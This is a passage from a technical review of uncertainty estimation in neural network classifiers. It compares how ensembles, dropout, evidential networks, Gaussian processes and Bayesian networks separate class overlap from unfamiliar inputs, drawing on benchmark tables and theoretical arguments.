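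Feature density also has an advantage when plausible models agree on inputs far from the training data. In a simple task with two crescent-shaped classes, a three-member ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and confident everywhere else, even far from the data. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that all members extend the boundary in the same way because the task is so easy. Feature density was low everywhere outside the crescents.

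The choice between entropy and mutual information matters much less on ordinary photographs, which include few ambiguous examples. The next table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with five members per ensemble.

| OOD data | Softmax entropy | Ensemble entropy | Ensemble mutual information | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
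| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.911 |

Mukhoti and colleagues explain that when class overlap is rare, high ensemble entropy nearly always means that the ensemble's members disagree, so entropy can substitute for a measure of disagreement. They think this is why much of the literature reports only entropy. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) gives another possible reason why mutual information is not the best score on such datasets: it is calculated from class probabilities, which are often badly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often the predictions are right.

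The near-perfect result for clothing does not carry over to harder OOD images. For networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a set of OOD photographs, the best density score was 0.632. Ensemble mutual information scored at most 0.580, and ensemble entropy performed close to chance.

### A filter that favours mutual information

The third step in making Ambiguous-MNIST complicates any test of mutual information on the dataset. In that step, Mukhoti and colleagues removed the images on which an ensemble disagreed, so the remaining ambiguous digits had low mutual information by construction. When a later ensemble also has low mutual information on these digits, this is partly because of the filter. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the networks they used to make the images and trained new ones, but networks trained on similar digits probably disagree about many of the same images.

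The filter did not use feature density, so the result for feature density is less open to this objection. That result may still have benefited indirectly, because the correlation between an ensemble's mutual information and low feature density was 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST. Removing images with high mutual information therefore probably also removed many with unusual features.

Weiss and colleagues consider Ambiguous-MNIST unsuitable as a standard test of detectors because it was built using a detector. They also found that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images have unambiguous labels. To make their own dataset, they train a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, push the two classes into separate clusters and generate images from the space between them. Part of the autoencoder supplies the label probabilities, so no uncertainty score affects which images are kept. Networks trained on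 their dataset had an average entropy of 1.22 on its ambiguous digits, compared with 0.88 for networks trained and tested on Ambiguous-MNIST.

When networks were trained only on clear digits, their two most probable classes matched the intended pair for 32% of the ambiguous images, compared with 95% when the training data included ambiguous digits. Average entropy was also lower, at 0.73 instead of 1.22. An ambiguous digit therefore tests a network's response to class overlap only if the network has learned from similar digits; otherwise the digit is partly an OOD input too.

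### Sixteen detectors on the new images

Weiss and colleagues used their images to compare 16 detectors, averaging over four network architectures. Each AUROC in the table measures how well a score separates ordinary test images from either ambiguous images or images of the wrong kind, meaning clothing for networks trained on digits and digits for networks trained on clothing. The ensembles had 20 members.

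| Score | Digit networks: ambiguous digits | Digit networks: clothing | Clothing networks: ambiguous clothing | Clothing networks: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Dropout mutual information | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Distance in feature space | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
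| Autoencoder error | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The distance score measures how far an input's features lie from those of training images in the predicted class, taking the features' covariance into account. It comes closest to flagging all unfamiliar images and no ambiguous ones. Autoencoder error, the difference between an image and its reconstruction, detected clothing among digits perfectly but detected digits among clothing no better than chance. An autoencoder that has learned to reproduce detailed clothing can apparently reproduce simple digits too.

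Ensemble mutual information distinguished clothing from ordinary digits with an AUROC of 0.88, and ambiguous digits from ordinary digits with an AUROC of 0.84. The second result could be a serious problem for the claim that mutual information is unaffected by class overlap, especially as these ambiguous digits had not been filtered by mutual information. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If ordinary digits have almost no mutual information, a tiny amount on ambiguous digits is enough for a high AUROC, even if clothing has far more. The results therefore don't settle how well mutual information separates clothing from ambiguous digits, though they do show that a low threshold chosen using ordinary digits alone would flag many ambiguous ones.

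### Sorting flagged inputs by cause

Density can also help sort inputs that another method has flagged. In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) compare the features of flagged inputs with those of labelled examples. They call an input OOD if its density is lower than that of every training example, and a boundary case if it lies close to correctly classified examples of a class other than the predicted one. They also have a category for inputs close to examples that the network misclassified.

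On Dirty-MNIST, the method identified all 1,000 clothing images as OOD and labelled no digits as OOD. If every Ambiguous-MNIST image counts as a boundary case, the method found 96% of them, and 96% of the images it labelled as boundary cases came from Ambiguous-MNIST. More than a third of Ambiguous-MNIST has unambiguous labels, so the method may partly recognise the look of generated images rather than ambiguity.

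Sun and colleagues then compared which of these categories different Bayesian methods flag. The 5% of inputs that a deep ensemble found most uncertain were almost all clothing. Monte Carlo dropout did much worse and rated some clothing among its most certain predictions. Sun and colleagues suggest that unusual images can produce such extreme values inside the network that switching off some units does not change the answer. The impossibly large tumour had a similar effect on logistic regression.

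### Bayesian networks on small processors

According to *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025), Dirty-MNIST has become the main community standard for testing whether Bayesian networks separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The usual plot shows the average entropy of the draws on the horizontal axis and mutual information on the vertical axis. Clear digits should lie near the origin, ambiguous digits along the horizontal axis and clothing along the vertical axis. Clothing lies along the vertical axis only if each draw is confident but the draws disagree, which is the ten-class equivalent of two peaks.

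Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, found this pattern for most images, but in some cases both scores were high. They used variational inference with independent weights. The AUROC for detecting clothing was 0.812 with a single hidden layer, 0.986 with LeNet-5 and 0.994 with ResNet-18. In Foong and colleagues' regression tests, models with independent weights missed the uncertainty between two clusters of data, but here the independence assumption did little harm in the larger networks. Clothing is so unlike digits that detecting it may not require the correlations between weights that mattered in the regression tests.

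Sampling requires a lot of computation for the small processors in phones and sensors. Klein and colleagues found that the average entropy was stable with few samples, but that mutual information needed many more, especially on clothing. They therefore replaced sampling with a single pass that carries a mean and variance through every layer and treats each value as Gaussian. The single pass ran up to 3,900 times faster. After further training, the AUROC was 0.904 with one hidden layer, 0.985 with LeNet-5 and 0.940 with ResNet-18.

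These results somewhat favour the faster method, because the researchers had rescaled its variances according to how well it detected OOD inputs. It also did worse than sampling on a harder task, detecting house numbers with networks trained on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs that includes scaled-down ImageNet images. The AUROC was 0.783 with the single pass and 0.862 with sampling. Klein and colleagues suspect that Gaussian values inside the network cannot represent the more complex predictive distributions, some with several peaks, that arise on harder data.

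## Six classifiers tested on synthetic data with known overlap

Nobody knows the true class probabilities of a photograph, so it is hard to say whether a classifier's uncertainty about it is justified. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated data from known formulas instead, so they could compare six classifiers' predictions with the true probabilities at any point, however far from the training data. They tested whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated, whether uncertainty falls as training data increase, and whether it rises with distance from them.

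### The data

Each input is a point on a plane. Its angle is uniformly distributed for both classes, so only its radius r, the distance from the centre, helps to classify it. The radius follows a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers with density proportional to r^(k−1) e^(−r/θ). In dataset A, the shape k and scale θ are 2 and 5 for class 1, and 6 and 3 for class 2. In dataset B, they are 2 and 3 for class 1, and 4 and 3 for class 2. The classes are equally common, so dividing one density by the other gives the odds of class 2:

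- Dataset A: 0.000286 r⁴ e^(−2r/15)
- Dataset B: r²/54

| Radius | True probability of class 2, dataset A | True probability of class 2, dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 700 | practically 0 | 0.9999 |

In dataset B, the probability of class 2 keeps rising with distance. In dataset A, it peaks at radius 30, falls back to 0.5 at about radius 63 and then approaches 0. A training set of 10,000 points has on average fewer than one point beyond radius 63, so it contains almost no evidence of this reversal. The classes overlap heavily in both datasets, so even someone who knew the formulas would classify only about 74% of points correctly.

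The training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points. The near OOD points had radii of 80 to 120, and the far ones 700 to 1,000.

### The six methods

Four of the methods use neural networks with ReLU units: a deep ensemble, an ensemble with "conflictual loss", an evidential network trained with Sensoy and colleagues' method, and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two are nonparametric, meaning they can become more complex as data accumulate. One, a Gaussian process classifier, has a prior that favours smooth functions. The other, a Dirichlet process mixture model, describes the data as a mixture of clusters, with no fixed limit on their number. Each cluster has its own position, width and class probability, with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior on the class probability. The mixture model is the only one of the six that also models how common each input is.

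Grefsrud and colleagues measured uncertainty for every method by the standard deviation of the distribution of class probabilities. This standard deviation is called the spread below.

### Training the members of an ensemble to disagree

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) introduced conflictual loss in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data and rise with model size, since a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They prove that mutual information calculated from the exact posterior never rises, on average, when new data are added.

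Ordinary deep ensembles often broke both rules. On CIFAR-10, mutual information fell in only 42% of cases when the training set was enlarged, and rose in only 15% of cases when the network was enlarged. Fellaji and colleagues conclude that the ensembles approximate the posterior poorly, because under the exact posterior, mutual information would fall on average as data is added. As in Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble members agreed when trained on very little data, which is when they should have disagreed most.

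Their remedy gives each network in the ensemble a class c to favour. The network's loss is

−Σ [log p(y | x) + λ log p(c | x)]

summed over the training examples. The extra term has the same effect as adding λ invented examples of class c for every real example. They set λ to 0.05, or one invented example for every 20 real ones. If the true probability of class c at some input is q, the best output is (q + λ)/(1 + λ). With two classes and q = 0.5, the network that favours class 1 should give it a probability of 0.524, and the network that favours class 2 should give class 1 a probability of 0.476. The hope is that these slight preferences grow into strong disagreement where data are scarce.

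With this loss, ensembles followed both rules in at least 96% of comparisons on each of three image datasets. The effect on detection was less consistent. The AUROCs below are averages over many training set and network sizes.

| Training data | OOD data | Deep ensemble | With conflictual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.691 | 0.742 |

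On MNIST, average mutual information on ordinary test images rose from 0.014 to 0.245, but detection became slightly worse. Greater disagreement improves detection only if disagreement rises more on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. The loss doesn't ensure this, because the invented examples use the same inputs as the real ones.

The formula also implies that some disagreement remains even with unlimited data. With two classes, the gap between the two kinds of network is λ/(1 + λ) wherever data are plentiful. Grefsrud and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.1, which gives a gap of 0.09 and a spread of about 0.045.

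### Results within the training distribution

All six methods were well calibrated up to about radius 30 in dataset A and radius 20 in dataset B, and their predictions moved closer to the truth as the training sets grew. Beyond these radii, some methods' predictions diverged from the truth. Only about 4% of the points in dataset A and 6% in dataset B lie that far out, so errors there barely affect a calibration score averaged over the whole test set.

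The average spread on test points fell with more training data for every method except the evidential network. This fits the argument, made by both Bengs and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, that the evidential loss, not the amount of data, determines the distribution's width. With conflictual loss, the spread stayed almost constant on dataset B, perhaps because of the permanent gap between members.

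### Results far from the data

At radii of 700 and more, nearly all the network-based methods gave class 2 a probability close to 1, with a spread close to 0. This prediction is correct in dataset B but wrong in dataset A, where the true probability is practically 0. Because the distribution of class probabilities was a narrow peak near 1 in both cases, no measure of its shape could have shown which prediction to trust.

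Grefsrud and colleagues suggest that the probabilities are extreme because ReLU networks are linear far from the data. As with the impossibly large tumour, the training data determine which extreme the networks predict. Class 2 becomes more common with distance over nearly the whole range of the training data, so plausible networks all learn this trend and extend it beyond the data. The preferences from conflictual loss are apparently too weak to reverse it.

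The main exception was the deep ensemble trained on 5,000 points from dataset A. Its members diverged, which produced a large but very noisy spread. A detector needs this disagreement, but Grefsrud and colleagues consider it unusual for a well-trained ensemble. The evidential network was also less extreme on dataset A, with noisy predictions around 0.9, but its spread was still close to 0.

The nonparametric models did better. The Gaussian process predicted about 0.5 with a large spread, which shrank somewhat with more data because the fitted variance of the functions was then smaller. The mixture model also had a large spread. Its averaged prediction was close to 0.5 with little training data but moved towards 1 with more, although its flat prior should have kept it at 0.5. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect a numerical error, since the model calculates class probabilities from extremely small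 densities.

They also tried many learning rates, network sizes and other settings for the network-based methods. Some settings gave less extreme predictions or a larger spread far from the ordinary data, but mostly in networks that fitted the ordinary data badly. Anyone who chooses settings by performance on ordinary data would probably reject those networks.

### Other activation functions and identical classes

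If the linear behaviour of ReLU units causes the false certainty, units with bounded outputs might prevent it. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Far from the data, the predicted probabilities levelled off at around 0.8, and the spread was no longer zero.

On dataset B, the spread of both kinds of ensemble rose clearly with distance when they had at least 1,000 training points, but at the near OOD points it was still much smaller than that of the nonparametric models. On dataset A, only the evidential network's spread rose, and its predictions varied greatly with the direction of the input. Dropout showed no distinct rise on either dataset. Bounded units therefore remove the extreme predictions but do not make the spread a reliable sign that an input is OOD.

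Another test used two classes with identical distributions, so the true probability of each class was 0.5 everywhere and the data contained no trend for the networks to extend. Far from the data, the predictions of both ensembles and dropout varied greatly with direction and training settings. With a low enough learning rate, the evidential network predicted 0.5 there with almost no spread. That shape indicates class overlap, but there was no training data there to justify such confidence.

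The Gaussian process failed in the same way. As the training set grew, the fitting procedure reduced the variance of its functions almost to zero, which removed the spread everywhere. Only the mixture model kept a spread of about 0.29, the standard deviation of its flat prior. The table summarises how the classifiers behaved far from the data when the networks used ReLU units.

| Method | Datasets A and B | Identical classes |
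|---|---|---|
| Ensembles and dropout | Near 1, almost no spread | Varies greatly with direction |
| Evidential network | Near 1 (about 0.9 and noisy on A), almost no spread | 0.5, almost no spread |
| Gaussian process | 0.5, large spread | 0.5, almost no spread |
| Mixture model | 0.5 or higher, large spread | 0.5, large spread |

Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three simple datasets and a few of the available methods. They think the network-based methods might work better on other kinds of data, such as those with discrete or bounded features. They advise scientists to test a method on synthetic data that resemble their own before relying on its uncertainty estimates.

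### Why spread follows overlap

Within the training distribution, the spread of all six methods was largest where the averaged prediction was near 0.5, although its size differed between methods. The Beta distribution explains this pattern. With a Beta(α, α) prior and N cases of the same kind, the variance of the class probability is

m(1 − m) / (N + 2α + 1)

where m is the averaged prediction. The spread is therefore proportional to √(m(1 − m)), which is greatest at m = 0.5. Where two classes overlap, the spread is larger than elsewhere even if the amount of data is the same. The next table compares two inputs, starting from a flat prior.

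| Observed cases | Averaged prediction | Spread | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of each class | 0.50 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| 26 of one class, 2 of the other | 0.90 | 0.054 | 0.023 |

The spread is the same for both inputs, although one has three times as much data, so the spread alone cannot distinguish overlap from a lack of data. Mutual information separates them better. When the spread is small, mutual information is roughly the variance divided by 2m(1 − m). This division cancels the effect of overlap and leaves 1/(2(N + 2α + 1)) nats, which depends only on the amount of data and the prior.

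However, mutual information cannot correct the networks' mistakes far from the data. Any distribution between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so if the averaged prediction is 0.999, the spread (standard deviation) cannot exceed 0.032. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is 0.011 bits in this case. The networks' near-zero spread was therefore right for an average near 1, and the error was in the average itself.

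Grefsrud and colleagues trace part of the problem to a conflict between calibration and caution. After s cases of class 2 among N, the averaged prediction is (s + α)/(N + 2α), which is right on average for every true probability only if α = 0. With α = 0, the prior puts all its weight on 0 and 1, so a single case of class 2 moves the prediction to 1 with no spread. With α = 1, the prediction after one case is 2/3. A larger α makes predictions more cautious where data are scarce, but it also adds a bias, which matters little where data are plentiful.

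Far from the training data, the ReLU networks behave as if they had a prior with α = 0. Grefsrud and colleagues find this interpretation tempting but caution against it, since the approximations in the methods could also cause this behaviour.

### Testing whether the spread is right

Synthetic data allow a direct comparison with the true class probabilities, but most users have only labels. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test of "epistemic calibration" that needs only one label per input. The test groups inputs with similar distributions of predicted class probabilities and calculates the share f of each group that belongs to class 1. In each group, the average squared distance between f and the model's draws p of the class 1 probability should equal the variance of those draws. The calibration error is the size of the mismatch, averaged over groups.

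However, the proof in the paper shows that the variance cancels out:

average of (f − p)² = (f − p̄)² + variance of p

The mismatch is therefore always (f − p̄)², where p̄ is the averaged prediction. This test is stricter than ordinary calibration because errors in groups with the same average prediction can't offset each other, but it doesn't check the size of the spread. If half the labels in a group are class 1, the group passes whether every draw is 0.5 or half the draws are 0 and half are 1. On two-class versions of CIFAR-10, Hoarau found low errors for Monte Carlo dropout and high errors for random forests (ensembles of decision trees). These results provide little evidence about whether either method's spread is correct.

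A test of the spread needs at least two labels per input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at an X-ray and predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The X-rays that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. If each X-ray has one label, the labels split evenly in both cases. But two doctors labeling independently would disagree about half of the ambiguous X-rays and none of the clear ones.

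Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, turn this idea into a calibration error for two classes. Among inputs with the same averaged prediction m and reported variance σ², the share of labels that are class 1 should be m, and the share of pairs in which both labels are class 1 should be m² + σ². For m = 0.5, a variance of 0 implies that both labels are class 1 in 25% of pairs, and the maximum variance of 0.25 implies 50%. They prove that adding a little random noise to the model's outputs lets them estimate the error from n pairs with an inaccuracy that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The same calculation can correct the reported variance. But pairs of labels are not always available. For example, Ahdritz and colleagues note that a health outcome happens only once per patient.

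This kind of calibration is also a different goal from OOD detection. It requires the variance to match how much the true probabilities differ among inputs that the model treats alike. In the dataset with identical classes, every true probability is 0.5, so the correct variance is 0. The evidential network's narrow peak far from the data would pass the test, while the mixture model's wide spread would fail because it implies that both labels are class 1 in a third of pairs, when the true share is a quarter. Yet of the two, only the mixture model's output could be used to flag these points as unfamiliar.

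## Exact Bayesian inference far from the training data

Many of the failures so far involved an approximate posterior, such as one from mean-field inference or a deep ensemble. The exact posterior might do better, and many researchers assume it would. Valdenegro-Toro expects epistemic uncertainty to be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it. Hofman and colleagues note that OOD detection is commonly used to judge the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

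*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) questioned this assumption, and *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) extended the argument. Both papers studied infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian inference can be exact, so approximation could not explain a failure to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

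### Infinitely wide networks

Take a network with one hidden layer of H units. Its output is

f(x) = b + Σ wⱼ h(aⱼ(x))

where aⱼ(x) is the signal entering unit j, h is the activation function and b is a constant term. The prior treats all weights as independent with mean 0. It gives each output weight a variance of σ_w²/H, so the total variance stays the same as the network gets wider. The sum then has many small independent terms, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as H grows. The values of f at several inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Deeper networks follow the same argument, one layer at a time.

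A Gaussian process with mean 0 is fully described by its kernel k(x, x'), the covariance between f(x) and f(x'). The activation function and the weight variances determine the kernel. In regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the training values and the value at a new input x are jointly Gaussian, so matrix algebra gives the exact posterior. Its variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

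Here K holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and k(x, X) holds those between x and each training input. The first term is the variance without any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The labels do not appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the disagreement among plausible functions depends only on where the training inputs lie.

### How the kernel shapes disagreement

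The RBF (radial basis function) kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs:

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2l²))

The length scale l sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Before training, the variance is 1 everywhere, and each training input lowers it only nearby. With one training input and a noise variance of 0.02, the variance is 0.02 at that input, 0.64 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away. Henning and colleagues compare this to estimating the density of inputs by placing a small bump on each training input and adding up the bumps. The variance is roughly a constant minus the estimated density, so it can serve as an OOD score.

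An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has a different kernel:

k(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x', x')) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where k₀(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x'/d, d is the number of features, σ_b² is the variance of the constant terms, and θ is the angle whose cosine is k₀(x, x') / √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x', x')). If σ_w² and σ_b² are both 1, the variance before any data arrive is 1.5 + ‖x‖²/(2d). It grows with distance from the origin, wherever the training data are. The covariance depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, not just on how far apart they are, so the comparison with density no longer holds.

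Henning and colleagues tested the kernels on 20 points from two clusters centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). The difference already appears with a single training point at each centre. The table uses their length scale of 1, noise variance of 0.02 and value of 1 for both weight variances.

| Input | Distance to nearest training point | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), a training point | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
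| (3, 1), near a training point | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| (0, 0), midway between the two | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| (10, 10), far away | 11.3 | 1.00 | 11.2 |

With the ReLU kernel, the variance is lower in the middle of the gap than at (3, 1), although the middle of the gap is twice as far from the nearest training point. A detector would therefore flag (3, 1) first. This is compatible with the wide error bars that Foong and colleagues found between two clusters, because the variance is still higher in the gap than at the training points.

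In a classifier, f would be the logit. With an RBF kernel, the logit far from the data returns to its prior, which has mean 0 and a constant variance. As the tumour example showed, the distribution of the predicted probability then has two peaks only if that variance is above 2. An RBF kernel with a variance of 1 would produce a single broad peak on unfamiliar inputs, and multiplying the kernel by 5 would produce two peaks. So the shape on unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior, even when inference is exact.

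### Finite networks and images

Real networks have finite width, so the researchers also sampled the posteriors of small networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They ran five chains of 5,000 steps each, discarded the early steps and kept 1,000 samples. Even at moderate widths, the networks' uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding Gaussian process. On another dataset, whose training points lay on two concentric rings, ReLU networks had too little uncertainty at the centre and between the rings.

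D'Angelo and Henning repeated the two-cluster experiment as a classification task. Samples from a ReLU network with five hidden units again gave similar predictions in regions without training data. Samples from networks with cosine or RBF units gave predictions that differed from one another there, because these networks' kernels resemble the RBF kernel. In a regression example, two priors over the weights that differed only in whether the variance shrank with network width both gave good fits to the data but very different uncertainty elsewhere.

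The RBF kernel lost its advantage on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate pairs of MNIST digits, using 1,000 images per pair. They treated the labels as −1 and 1 so that inference stayed exact. The OOD inputs were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives averages over five pairs.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
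|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

D'Angelo and Henning explain that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are. Some OOD images were closer to a training image than some ordinary test digits were, so no length scale could separate them all. The ReLU kernel's score of 0.995 shows that a kernel without a clear theoretical justification can still do well on a particular test. It may have done well because it gives a higher prior variance to inputs with larger values, and clothing images have more bright pixels than digit images do. If so, it might fail on dark OOD images.

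Approximation and training can still cause part of the problem. In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 with their infinitely wide Bayesian counterparts. They sampled the posterior because classification has no exact formulas. Ordinary convolutional networks had an average confidence of 0.718 on house numbers and 0.812 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.463 and 0.474 for their Bayesian counterparts. They conclude that training partly causes the ordinary networks' poor calibration.

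Lower confidence on OOD images does not necessarily make them easier to detect, because the Bayesian model was also less confident on CIFAR-10. The reported accuracies and calibration errors imply an average confidence on CIFAR-10 of about 0.61 for the Bayesian model and up to 0.86 for the ordinary network. Average confidence therefore fell by about 0.15 for both models between CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it fell more for the Bayesian model (about 0.14 compared with 0.05), so better inference may have made those images easier to detect.

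### Two hypotheses that differ everywhere

Henning and colleagues also use a thought experiment to argue that Bayes' rule does not by itself make predictions disagree on unfamiliar inputs. In it, only two hypotheses, g and h, are possible, and their predictions differ at every input. The training data come from g and cover a limited region. Once the data rule out h, only g's predictions remain, so there is no disagreement inside or outside that region.

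For example, let g give class 1 a probability of 0.9 at every input, while h gives it 0.1. If the two hypotheses start equally plausible, the predictive distribution at every input has two peaks, at 0.9 and 0.1, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Each label of class 1 multiplies the odds in favour of g by 9, and each label of class 0 divides them by 9. After nine labels of class 1 and one of class 0, the odds are about 43 million to 1. The distribution at every input now has a single peak at 0.9, however far the input is from the ten examples.

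The inference is correct, and if one of the two hypotheses must be true, the distant predictions can be trusted. But the distant inputs are still out-of-distribution, and the shape of the predictive distribution no longer shows this. Disagreement between functions can be used to detect them only if the model allows functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Neural networks can represent many such functions, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this flexibility alone does not ensure that the posterior still gives them weight.

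D'Angelo and Henning illustrate the same problem with a more realistic example, 35 noisy points from a sine wave. With an RBF prior, the model became uncertain beyond the data, but with a prior restricted to periodic functions, it continued the wave and stayed confident. The periodic prior also predicted better, with an average test error of 0.014 compared with 0.029. Its log marginal likelihood, which measures how well a prior predicts the training data, was higher by 4.1, which favours it by about 58 to 1. A researcher who chose the prior by either measure would therefore choose the periodic one, even though its uncertainty would not reveal OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalisation and high uncertainty on OOD inputs can conflict.

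This also complicates using OOD benchmarks to compare approximations of the posterior, because a good score does not show that an approximation is close to the exact posterior if the exact posterior would itself do badly. D'Angelo and Henning suggest reversing the test by generating inputs on which the model is confident and checking whether they resemble the training data. When they searched two-dimensional slices of image space for the points where the model was most certain, those found with the ReLU kernel barely looked like digits.

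### Unlimited training data

In a related argument, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) contend in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong measure of whether an input is OOD. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior collapses onto one setting of the parameters, so epistemic uncertainty disappears. OOD inputs can still occur, since a classifier that has seen every possible picture of cats and dogs can still receive a picture of an aeroplane.

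To illustrate this, they took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian last layer with the Laplace approximation to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a model with a single setting of the parameters. The tumour classifier behaved similarly when 100 times as much data turned its two peaks into one. The ImageNet experiment covers only uncertainty in the last layer, so it does not show how quickly the posterior over a whole network would narrow.

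D'Angelo and Henning point out that disagreement may remain outside the region the data come from, even with unlimited data. Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, show that, for Gaussian processes with noise-free observations, whether it remains depends on the kernel. With Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the variance at a point falls to zero only if observations come arbitrarily close to that point. With an RBF kernel, observations that fill any small region drive the variance to zero everywhere, because the functions are so smooth that their values in one region determine the rest.

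The unlimited-data argument therefore applies to the RBF kernel, which Henning and colleagues used as their example of good behaviour, but not to Matérn kernels. With a realistic amount of data, though, the RBF variance far from the training data stays close to its prior value.

Li and colleagues also show failures that do not depend on the amount of data. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. A model can also be uncertain about familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and separating these from OOD photographs by predictive uncertainty gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet against three OOD datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution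 images, scores based on the highest class probability accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

### Priors over functions

If the prior determines where predictions disagree, a better prior might solve the problem. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, argue that the usual independent Gaussian prior on weights says little about the resulting functions, so a network can behave unpredictably away from the data. They specify the desired outputs directly. During training, they add random noise to the training inputs to produce points x̃ around the edge of the data, and they add a second term to the loss:

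−log p(y | x) + γ KL(wide distribution ‖ prediction at x̃)

The second term penalises confident predictions at the noisy inputs, and γ sets its weight. On a one-dimensional regression task with training data in two bands, an ordinary variational network was overconfident outside the bands. Training with the second term prevented this overconfidence. Hafner and colleagues expect uncertainty at the edge of the data to spread to all inputs beyond it, which would remove the need for examples of every kind of OOD input.

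D'Angelo and Henning object that methods of this kind enforce the desired behaviour only in a region that someone must choose in advance. In their example, a network prior matched a chosen Gaussian process inside such a region but not outside it. They liken choosing the region to training on OOD examples, with the same coverage problem.

Training for uncertainty can also make predictions worse. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give all classes equal probability on photographs from another dataset. Detection improved for most kinds of unfamiliar object, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the familiar classes. Hafner and colleagues' method may avoid some of this loss because it centres the wide distribution on the original label, so the network still learns to predict that label for a noisy input.

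### Unfamiliar inputs and untrustworthy labels

Another reply is that epistemic uncertainty was never meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) treats OOD detection as a question about the input's source and epistemic uncertainty as one about its label. It therefore rejects OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty, although it reports that an ensemble version of its own method was the best detector in its comparison.

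On this view, the model's distant predictions in the two-hypothesis example need no warning, because they are correct. The reply works less well for the dogs classified as trucks. That prediction was untrustworthy because neither label was correct, but the model was built on the assumption that every input belongs to one of its classes. Disagreement over whether an input is a car or a truck cannot measure the chance that it is neither.

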